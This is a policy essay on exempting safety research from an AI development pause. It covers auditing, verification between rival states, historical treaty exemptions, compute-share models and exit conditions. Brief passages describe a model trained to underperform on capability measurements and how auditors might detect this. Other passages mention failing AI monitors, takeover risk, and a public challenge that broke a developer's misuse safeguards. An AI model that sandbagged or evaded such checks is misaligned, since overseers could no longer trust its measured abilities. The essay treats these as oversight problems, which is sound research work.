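| How the exemption stretches | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A team relabels capabilities research as safety research | The code, data or measure of success doesn't fit the project's description, or many projects change category as the pause begins | The company has genuinely moved staff and compute to safety |
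| Exempt results reach product or training teams | Code, data or methods from exempt work appear in their projects | Both teams used the same published research |
| Work moves to outside compute | Research results arrive with no matching job in the log, or payments to outside AI and computing firms rise | The company has bought ordinary services |
| The same staff do safety and capabilities work | People with access to exempt results also plan or build the next frontier model | The company has too few specialists to separate the jobs |

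None of these signs proves anything without further investigation. For example, Anthropic moved capabilities researchers to alignment and security in 2026, which would naturally have caused a sudden change in project categories.

Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about outside compute and misclassified projects because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A manager may choose the more convenient category for a mixed project, or not count a supplier's work as the company's own. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to include an explicit statement that the company isn't doing either. Someone would then have to check before making the statement, and the company would be easier to penalise if the statement were false.

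The boundary between serving customers and internal research needs particular attention because a customer could use a public model to produce training data and send it back to the developer. AI Futures would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, and auditors would check that they complied. Auditors would also compare the log with the company's chip purchases and cloud contracts, since the log could be accurate for the chips it covers but omit others.

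Auditors should also keep measuring the capabilities of the company's internal models. In a full pause, any clear improvement would need an explanation, while under a limit on compute, auditors would have to judge whether a model was improving too fast. An unexplained improvement would give them a reason to investigate even when every project seemed to comply, though it wouldn't show which project was responsible and might come from better software around the model.

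A company might train a model to do badly on these measurements. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model a little on AI R&D tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged, and by using AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. In a pause, auditors should do this training on a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.

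### When the parties are rival states

Within one country, a government can appoint auditors, make companies give them access, and punish companies that lie. AI Futures thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough in that case. When rival states check each other, either government may be helping its own companies cheat. No court has authority over both states, and an employee who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors might be prosecuted for espionage.

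The two sides would also have to agree on the auditors, and probably give them more access than a domestic regulator would need. States can tamper with chips and data centres in ways that few companies could. They could also have unmonitored chips outside the agreement, which AI Futures calls "dark compute". Inspectors would therefore have to check a log and also search for data centres that weren't in it.

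Researchers are developing tools for checking data centres without trusting the other side's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies mainly on network taps, devices that record the data passing between machines. The system commits to a record of this evidence, so that any later change would be noticed. Separate hardware, sealed off from any outside connection, can then re-run declared work. Simple components, which each side can secure for itself, compare the results and control what information leaves the sealed environment.

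*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that if states made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a facility that both sides had verified, where they could analyse evidence without revealing the underlying secrets.

The tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Safety researchers would then have almost no data centres to use, even with an exemption. The parties could start with one jointly monitored data centre for exempt work and reopen others as the tools improved.

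Even with finished tools, somebody would still have to read the code to decide whether a job was safety research, because re-running the job can only confirm that the declared code produced the declared result. AI Futures suggests using AI auditors to protect the secrets in that code, because people can shut down an AI and erase its memory after an inspection. But both governments would have to trust the auditing model, and after the failures of AI monitors in 2026, that would take a lot of testing.

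Rival states would also need to agree in advance what to do when a check failed. The cause might be a hardware fault, or the failure might be the first sign of a secret programme, and a government that assumed the worst could end the pause over an error. The states could allow requests for more evidence in stages, with a deadline for each, so that neither side had to choose between ignoring a failed check and abandoning the agreement.

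These difficulties are a reason for rival states to agree on a narrower exemption than a single government could manage. They could begin by exempting work that inspectors can recognise from what ran on the chips, such as tests of finished models that involve no further training. They could add alignment experiments later, perhaps in the shared data centre, once each side had some experience of how the other behaved.

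## How research exemptions in earlier bans worked

Critics of an AI exemption predict that developers would stretch it to cover work it wasn't meant to allow. Three earlier bans with research exemptions left enough of a record to test this prediction: the moratorium on commercial whaling, the ban on biological weapons, and a pause in American funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These famous cases aren't a representative sample, because exemptions that work well attract little attention.

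### Scientific whaling

Article VIII of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) lets a member government issue its citizens special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever limits it "thinks fit", and the hunt is exempt from the rest of the treaty. The government must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty's decision-making body, and pass on results at least once a year. The whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so a research hunt can also produce meat for sale.

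Members of the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, which under the treaty would have left it free to continue, but withdrew the objection in 1986. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. The catches below are sums of the yearly figures in the Commission's *Total catches*, which include whales that crews killed but lost.

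| Japanese programme | Seasons | Planned catch per year | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Antarctic (JARPA) | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300 minke whales, later about 400 | 6,816 |
| Second Antarctic (JARPA II) | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | About 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales | 3,911 |
| Third Antarctic (NEWREP-A) | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke whales | 1,337 |
| North Pacific and coastal | 1994 to 2019 | Varied | 5,573 |
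| Total | | | 17,637 |

That is about 550 whales a year. In the 31 years before the moratorium, Japan killed 840 whales under special permits, or 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. WWF campaigns against whaling, but even if its figure is well off, Japan's catch under research permits rose sharply just as it lost the right to hunt whales commercially.

The moratorium still greatly reduced Antarctic whaling. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed 4,969 minke whales there in 1986–87. The Soviet fleet then stopped, and Japan's largest Antarctic catch under a permit, in 2005–06, was 866 whales. The ban also had a gap besides the permit clause. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and killed about 13,700 minke whales between 1993 and 2019 without having to claim a research purpose.

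Japan's government issued its Antarctic research whaling permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that it subsidised and supervised. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee reviewed each programme's plan before the first permit and knew how many whales the fleet killed, but it couldn't refuse a permit. In 2005, 63 of the committee's participants declined to review the plan for JARPA II because the committee hadn't finished reviewing its predecessor, JARPA. Japan went ahead with JARPA II anyway.

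### The court's test

Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in May 2010, and the court ruled in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia wanted it to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The judges declined to adopt these or to write a definition of their own. They divided the treaty's phrase into two questions:

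1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research, meaning that the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The second question doesn't depend on anyone's private motives. A programme can still qualify if an official also wants to keep the whaling fleet employed, but the research objectives alone must justify the number of whales killed. The programme may sell the meat to pay for research but may not kill extra whales to raise money. The court also expected the government that issued the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision.

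The answer to the first question was broadly yes. On the second, the judges considered seven aspects of the programme:

| Aspect | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Lethal methods | Reasonable in principle, but Japan had no studies of whether other methods would do |
| Scale | Japan had doubled the minke target, although the aims of the two programmes overlapped considerably |
| Choice of sample sizes | The plan didn't fully explain the figure of 850, and the fin and humpback samples were too small for their purpose |
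| Plan against practice | The fleet killed about 450 minke whales a year, 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet Japan never revised the plan |
| Time frame | The programme had no end date |
| Scientific output | Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, using data from seven and two whales, after the fleet had killed about 3,600 |
| Cooperation | Japan gave little evidence of work with other research institutes |

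The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also noted that the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

The count of two papers fairly represents JARPA II but understates Japanese whale research as a whole. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) lists 19 peer-reviewed papers for 1989 to 1991 alone, most of them in the IWC's reports. Some used sightings rather than dead whales. Because the research was real, the programme would have passed a test that required only that some science was being done.

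Judge Yusuf, one of the four dissenters, thought it inconsistent to call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for purposes of research (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*). He also argued that judging a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job, not the court's. The first objection seems weak, because a programme can contain some research and still kill far more whales than the research needs. The second is stronger, but the committee had no power to enforce its view.

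The judgment limited the exemption only for a while. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15 and then proposed a new programme with a target of 333 a year. An IWC expert panel concluded that the proposal did "not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", as Mongabay's *Expert panel rebukes Japan's new whaling proposal* (2015) reported. Japan did further work in response and began the hunt in the winter of 2015–16, after the IWC's Scientific Committee had reviewed that work. According to Japan's own account of the review, the *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) by its Fisheries Agency and Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the committee agreed that Japan had made substantial progress on several recommendations.

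In October 2015 Japan also excluded disputes about living marine resources from the cases it would automatically accept at the court. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *ICJ and Japan* that the reason was that the UN's law of the sea convention has its own procedure for such disputes, in which scientific experts can take part. Whatever the motive, the exclusion made it much harder for another country to bring the same kind of case.

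Japan ended its use of the exemption by leaving the treaty. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it planned to resume commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The Japanese fleet killed 640 whales under permits in 2018, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, and 307 commercially in 2020.

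### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, exempts work according to its purpose. It bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as vaccines do. The clause doesn't specify any quantities, and it doesn't list research among the banned activities. The convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins for hostile purposes, with no such exemption.

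Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government decides for itself which of its projects are protective. The convention created no body to inspect them. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action there, as the Soviet Union could.

The Soviet government was one of three that kept the treaty's official copies. Around the time it signed, it began expanding its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat's institutes did legitimate medical work and also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and anthrax. At its height, the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

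In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak but couldn't enter the city to prove it, and outside scientists couldn't investigate there until 1992.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American teams visited several sites in 1991, and the following year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before foreign inspectors had seen the main military laboratories. The US government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

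The treaty's exemption for protective work helped Soviet leaders hide their weapons program. A country that makes vaccines has good reasons to keep dangerous germs, large fermenters and sealed laboratories, so a satellite photograph of a building that housed them proved very little. The program is still a poor example of a stretched exemption, because no honest reading of "protective" covers filling warheads with anthrax. Soviet leaders were breaking the treaty in secret and might have done so whatever it said.

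Honest defensive work can also come close to what a ban prohibits. In the late 1990s the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it, without live germs, to find out how well it would spread them. Officials defended the project, called Clear Vision, as protective, but some in the government doubted that the treaty allowed anyone to build such a device for any reason. AI red-teaming raises a similar problem, because a team often has to build an attack to find out how much harm it could do.

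From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and would expose defence and trade secrets. Member countries exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but in most years fewer than half have filed one.

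### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and to test vaccines and drugs. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new government funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause didn't apply to privately funded work.

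As written, the exemption was narrow. The head of a funding agency could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause did not cover tests of natural strains unless the tests were likely to make the strains more dangerous.

Early reports put the number of halted projects at 18. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told reporters that it had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later allowed ten to proceed, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the ten turned out not to fit the pause's definition, and NIH let others continue because it judged them important enough for public health.

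An exemption rate of nearly half could mean that the exemption was stretched, but it could equally mean that the pause was too broad. For example, the MERS virus doesn't normally infect ordinary mice, so researchers had to adapt it to mice before testing treatments on them. That made the virus more harmful in a mammal, so the pause covered the work. Few people would have wanted to delay MERS drugs for that reason.

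NIH was the main funder of this research and also decided which projects were exempt. A federal advisory board and the National Academies debated the policy in public, and a contractor wrote a long assessment of the risks and benefits, but none ruled on individual projects. Outsiders had no good way to check whether a particular exemption was justified.

In 2016, NIH made a decision that later became notorious. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, had asked whether the pause covered its plan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and argued that it didn't. NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The agency therefore relied on the researchers to tell it when their own experiment should stop. In 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one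 of the combined viruses had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth hadn't reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

In December 2017, a system of review replaced the pause. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services had to consider any proposal reasonably expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt from review. The panel kept its members and deliberations secret, which critics resented. It reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, faulted the department for never defining "reasonably anticipated", the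 phrase that determined which proposals the panel saw. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

### What carries over to AI

Scientific whaling is the best evidence for the critics' prediction, and the conditions that produced it would be easy to recreate in AI. The body that granted the exemption wanted the work to continue, the whale meat it produced was valuable, and reviewers could object but not refuse permission. Anthropic already decides for itself which projects qualify for its 14-day exemption. If a developer may also train its next model on the results of exempt work, that work will have a valuable by-product too.

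The court's test would be useful here because a regulator could apply it without defining safety research. Suppose a team asks to run 500 copies of a new model for a month to study reward hacking. The regulator could ask why the team needs 500, whether an older model would do, and, if the team ended up using only 200, what it changed as a result. These questions parallel the court's questions about sample sizes, non-lethal methods and the gap between plan and practice. The developer should have to answer them because it chose the numbers.

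The test works less well when a small project can do great damage. Killing ten whales does about a tenth of the harm of killing a hundred, so scale was a good measure of abuse. But a single inexpensive discovery about training could greatly speed up AI capabilities research. In this respect AI is closer to virology, where one altered virus can cause great harm, and a regulator has to assess what an experiment might produce before it starts.

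AI work is also much easier to redirect. A whaling fleet takes months to complete a season, and a vaccine plant needs preparation before it can make weapons. The same staff can use a model to run an alignment experiment and, a minute later, use it on the same chips to look for a better training method. An inspection in the morning would not show what the model did that afternoon.

But computers can log their activity as it happens. The teams that visited Soviet laboratories in 1991 had to infer past work from equipment and evasive answers, whereas an auditor of AI work could consult the logs. Logs could also help enforce a condition like NIH's. If a pause allowed an experiment only while a model's score on AI R&D tasks stayed below some level, the monitoring system could stop the experiment and alert the regulator when the score reached that level, without waiting for the developer to report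 it. But a secret data centre would be as hard to police through logs as Biopreparat was through declarations.

The whaling case took nearly four years from application to judgment, and Japan killed 794 more whales in the Antarctic during that time. A regulator that took as long to rule on a disputed AI project might still be deciding when the pause ended.

A party that dislikes how others police an exemption may leave the whole agreement. When Japan left the whaling convention, it gave up its Antarctic hunt and killed fewer whales. A country that left an AI pause would probably resume building more capable models immediately. Its partners would therefore have much more reason to tolerate a doubtful research project than Australia had to tolerate a doubtful whale hunt.

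## Setting the size and length of the exemption

Anyone who exempts safety research from a pause also has to decide how much compute it may use, and for how long.

### How much compute to allow

In August 2026, AI Futures suggested that each frontier company should spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. These limits would apply once AI had fully automated software engineering. The safety share would start at about 5%, and the government would raise it to 25% once the rules seemed to be producing safety research without much capabilities progress.

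Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, according to Gan. A quarter of all its compute would be several times that amount.

Some safety research also improves capabilities, so the 5% understates how much capabilities work the company is doing. Let *c* be the share of compute for capabilities research, *s* the share for safety research, and *k* the part of the safety work that acts as capabilities work. The effective capabilities share is then:

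$$e = c + k\,s$$

AI Futures assumes that the spillover is worth another 5% of compute, so *k* is 0.2 and the effective share is 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10%, twice the share that would appear in the company's accounts. The effective share is 15% if *k* is 0.4 and 17.5% if *k* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *k*, which probably varies a lot between projects. It should be close to zero for work on protecting a model from theft, but it was high for RLHF.

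Because the customer minimum reserves 70% of compute for serving customers, capabilities research can't use more than 30%, even if every safety project is really capabilities research.

The source of the extra safety compute also matters. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and the safety share rises from 5% to 25%. If the extra compute comes from capabilities research, the effective share falls from 26% to 10%. If it comes from customer use and capabilities research stays at 5%, the effective share rises from 6% to 10%.

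### What spillover does to the timetable

Doubling a lab's compute doesn't double its rate of discovery. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. In Gan's baseline, a company's total compute doubles every six months. A company that puts half of it into capabilities research takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. For a constant effective share *e*, in percent, the number of months is:

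$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{\sqrt{e/50}}\right)$$

The constant 1.83 is the amount of research done in the original 18 months, so the formula gives 18 when *e* is 50. The table applies Gan's formula to AI Futures' shares, a combination neither published.

| Part of safety work that acts as capabilities work (*k*) | Effective capabilities share | Months to reach the endpoint | Delay in months |
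|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33 | 15 |
| 0.2, as AI Futures assumes | 10% | 28 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 25 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | 30% | 21 | 3 |

The first bit of spillover shortens the delay the most. Raising spillover from zero to 0.2 cuts the delay by five months, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts it by less than three more. This follows from the square root, because extra compute helps most when researchers have very little.

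Spillover therefore does the most damage under a full pause. If capabilities research stops completely but safety research keeps 25% of compute, and *k* is 0.2, the effective share is 5%. By Gan's formula, the company would reach the endpoint in 33 months without breaking any rule. Holding progress to a twentieth of its normal rate, the figure used earlier to illustrate a long pause, would require an effective share of about 0.1%.

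Part of the problem is that a 25% exemption allows more compute as the total grows. Fixing the amount at its first-day level would extend the 33 months to about 100, so an exemption for a long pause should specify chip-hours rather than a percentage. Both estimates are rough, because the square root is only an assumption and these shares are far below anything a frontier company has tried. But the advantage of a fixed amount doesn't depend on the exact curve.

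A cap also has to specify what counts toward it. Suppose the cap is 15% and the company spends another 25% on safety research. If the cap covers only work that the company calls capabilities research, a *k* of 0.2 brings the effective share to 20%. If the cap also covers spillover, the safety research uses up five of the 15 points at a *k* of 0.2 and all 15 at a *k* of 0.6. Dean and Larsen choose the stricter version, counting any project with a positive effect on capabilities.

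### How much time the proposed limits would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for the very fast progress they expect once AI does most AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable.

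Waiting periods of the length that Amodei proposes would buy less time:

| Limit | Who modelled it | Delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Dean and Larsen | About a year | The intelligence explosion |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
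| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. For the 60- to 90-day figures, Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. For the 14-day figures, Lifland assumes that Anthropic keeps its wait throughout the automation of AI research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay.

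A waiting period delays more distant milestones by longer, because each new model starts its research late and the losses accumulate. Gould and Bostock estimate about 2.1 days of delay for each day of a 60-day wait and 2.6 for each day of a 14-day wait, so the first days of waiting add the most delay. They compare their results with Amodei's hope that pacing could provide "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would provide about four months. Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation, because they used AI Futures' model of AI progress.

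These estimates treat spillover differently. AI Futures included it when modelling its 70%, 25% and 5% shares. Dean and Larsen put mixed research under the cap, so their estimate holds only if the work outside the cap has very little effect on capabilities. The waiting-period estimates assume that the new model isn't used in AI R&D until the wait ends, which is equivalent to assuming that exempt work has no spillover. But Anthropic lets its safety staff use the new model from the first day. If their work gave capabilities research a fifth of the help it would normally get from the new model, the 126 days would fall to about 100, by simple proportion.

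Spillover hardly matters for the pre-training delay, because all other research continues anyway.

### Compute caps and waiting periods compared

elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has little effect until the difference between old and new models grows. They would combine the two if it were politically feasible. Otherwise, they would push for whichever was clearly easier to get adopted.

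New evidence about Anthropic favours caps. METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's AI R&D. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more compute as well. After allowing for this, AI's part falls below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on both research labour, *L*, and research compute, *C*:

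$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, cutting capabilities compute from 50% of the total to 15% would slow progress to about 58% of its previous pace, if labour stayed the same. A waiting period mainly reduces labour, because it makes researchers rely on older AI. To slow progress as much, it would have to remove nearly two thirds of the research labour, counting people and AI together. Using the previous model instead of the latest is unlikely to reduce labour that much today, but it might once AI does most of the work.

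The timing of the slowdown matters as well as its length. AI Futures notes that a constant cap produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks extra time is worth less than it would be later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* criticizes pauses on similar grounds and proposes limits on AI R&D compute that change over time, plus a tax on deploying highly capable models. A cap that tightened as models improved would fix much of this problem, but it would require measuring capability well.

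A cap also helps safety research because it limits what the company works on but leaves the newest model available for everything else. Alignment researchers can then use the model without an exemption, whereas a waiting period keeps it from them unless the rule includes one. A drafter who expects the exemption to be hard to police could choose a cap for that reason alone, if some capabilities research is tolerable.

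### Who gives up the compute

Gan's main question is whether safety research should get its extra compute from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, danger rises with capability, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Here *H* is the total danger over the period from automated coding to the endpoint. At full speed, with 50% of compute for capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, *P* is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by AI Futures and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.

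Gan then lets the regulator move some compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Capabilities research keeps its 50%, so no capabilities are delayed. If safety research's share rises to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the regulator imposes the same total loss on customers but mostly at the start, the probability falls to 51%. When the starting probability is 25% instead, the early plan reduces it to 14%.

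These two results describe the same improvement. *H* falls by just under half in each, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

The best plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway to the endpoint. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less when compute is taken early because the models they lose access to are weaker. AI Futures would instead start with a small share and increase it, because auditors first have to learn how much capabilities work gets through, a problem that Gan's main results assume away. A drafter could do both by running the small trial before the pause, so that the exemption is ready at full size on the first day. AI Futures recommends piloting a safety share of 5 to 20% now.

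More compute also brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of a company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would then increase learning by only about 60%, while exposing five times as much compute to misuse.

Whether the compute for exempt research should come from customers or from capabilities research depends on how much of its compute the company already uses for research. Gan finds that above about 64%, taking it from capabilities research sacrifices less, whatever customers could do with the compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. That includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be lower, but the figures support taking compute from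 capabilities research.

A full pause frees the compute used for capabilities research, and somebody must decide where it goes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, distinguishes a pause that sends all of it to customers from one that moves all of it into safety research. From Gan's starting shares, the second kind would give safety research a 55% share, which the paper assumes is actually used for safety research. If *k* were 0.2, the effective capabilities share would be 11%, slightly more than under AI Futures' limits, which let capabilities research continue. A pause can therefore permit more capabilities progress than a cap if the exemption is large enough.

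Gan's results are a good reason to measure spillover, the extent to which safety research advances capabilities, before setting the size of the exemption. Gan tested plans against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, a plan fixed in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable plan chosen with full knowledge. With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points at the 11.5% budget, if customers could use all the compute freed at the end. Knowing beforehand whether there would be spillover removed that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce it.

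In Gan's model, however, spillover is partly helpful, because safety work that also advances capabilities delays the finished technology less, so the regulator can accept more of it. A pause is meant to prevent that progress in capabilities. The fall from 75% to 51% also assumes no spillover and a single company whose rivals don't respond, so it is weak evidence of how well an exemption would work in a real pause.

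### When a rival keeps going

Rivals limit how long the exemption can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same kind of model to two countries, a leader and a rival. If the rival does not advance, the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% by requiring its researchers to use older models. If the rival keeps racing, the same requirement raises the global chance from 80% to 87%, under one of the paper's assumptions about how the race ends. The rival's contribution rises from 13% to 36% because it gets further while the leader waits.

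The same paper estimates a 41% global chance of catastrophe under AI Futures' shares of 5% for capabilities research and 25% for safety research. These estimates of catastrophe all depend on assumed risks, so the direction in which they change is more useful than the size of the change. A longer wait isn't automatically safer, and a country acting alone should base the length of its wait on how far ahead it is.

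AI Futures expects an American pause to last about a year, which is probably too short to finish the research. Lifland doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the work. To Lifland, Amodei seems more optimistic about what can be done without an international agreement, because Amodei's essay seldom mentions one.

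### What the research must deliver

A rule that ended a one-year national pause only when researchers had solved alignment would either never end the pause or force somebody to pretend. A more realistic target is enough evidence to train one somewhat more capable model and keep it under control. For example, the developer could have to show that:

- outside teams can reproduce a method that reduces the model's known faults, and the effect survives audits that the method's developers didn't design
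- the monitors catch most of the deliberate attacks that an independent team hides among ordinary work
- the safeguards against misuse survive a long public attempt to break them
- somebody has authority to stop the next training run, and has rehearsed doing so.

The third requirement should be public because private tests can be misleading. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None got harmful output on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

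If the research doesn't produce the expected results, the exemption shouldn't continue automatically. The regulator could ask which results were late and whether more compute would help. A project that has used its whole allowance for a year without producing a result others can reproduce should normally lose it to another team.

The developer is a poor judge of when to resume development, because it gains from doing so. The auditors who approved the exempt projects aren't ideal either, since they would be assessing the results of their own decisions. AI Futures suggests having several outside organisations with employee-level access estimate the risk of a company's future work, then taking a weighted average of their estimates. It proposed this for regulating companies that are still developing AI, but the method would suit the decision to resume.

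The choice of threshold needs care. AI Futures gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, a limit it calls enormously high. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 42%. Assessors would also face pressure from companies eager to restart, and nobody could prove that an estimate was biased.

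### Finke's exit conditions

Finke asks the same question about an international agreement. He assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the compute used to train AI, and looks for conditions under which they could raise the limit in steps. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none defined a successful outcome that would end the treaty. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave early.

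Finke grades each possible condition on accuracy (whether it tracks the real risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met), how much freedom it leaves to governments, and how well it has worked before. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important, followed by governments' freedom.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
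| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare for it |
| An extraordinary event that lets a country withdraw | Low | Low | Other countries may dispute the reason |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone can stage an incident, and weak models behaving well proves little about strong ones |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Governments would have to give up a great deal of control |
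| Progress in safety research and other preparation | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how to measure it |
| None, so the limit has no planned end | Medium | High | It may continue after the danger has passed |

Of the possible conditions for ending the pause, only progress in preparation scores high on accuracy, and exempt research would supply much of the evidence for that progress. The exemption therefore affects how the agreement ends. If it is too narrow, researchers can't produce the evidence, and the parties have to rely on a set date for ending the pause. If developers control the exemption, they can produce the evidence that favours them.

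Finke proposes postponing the hardest decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the governments' approval. If the governments couldn't agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is sensible because five years of exempt research should teach people a good deal about which tests to trust.

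Because the agreement lapses by default, a government that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Extending the agreement automatically unless most parties vote against it would remove the incentive to stall, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

Any country could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the others would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. An exemption weakens this protection somewhat, because a country with a well-equipped safety programme could switch it to capabilities research on the day its notice expired.

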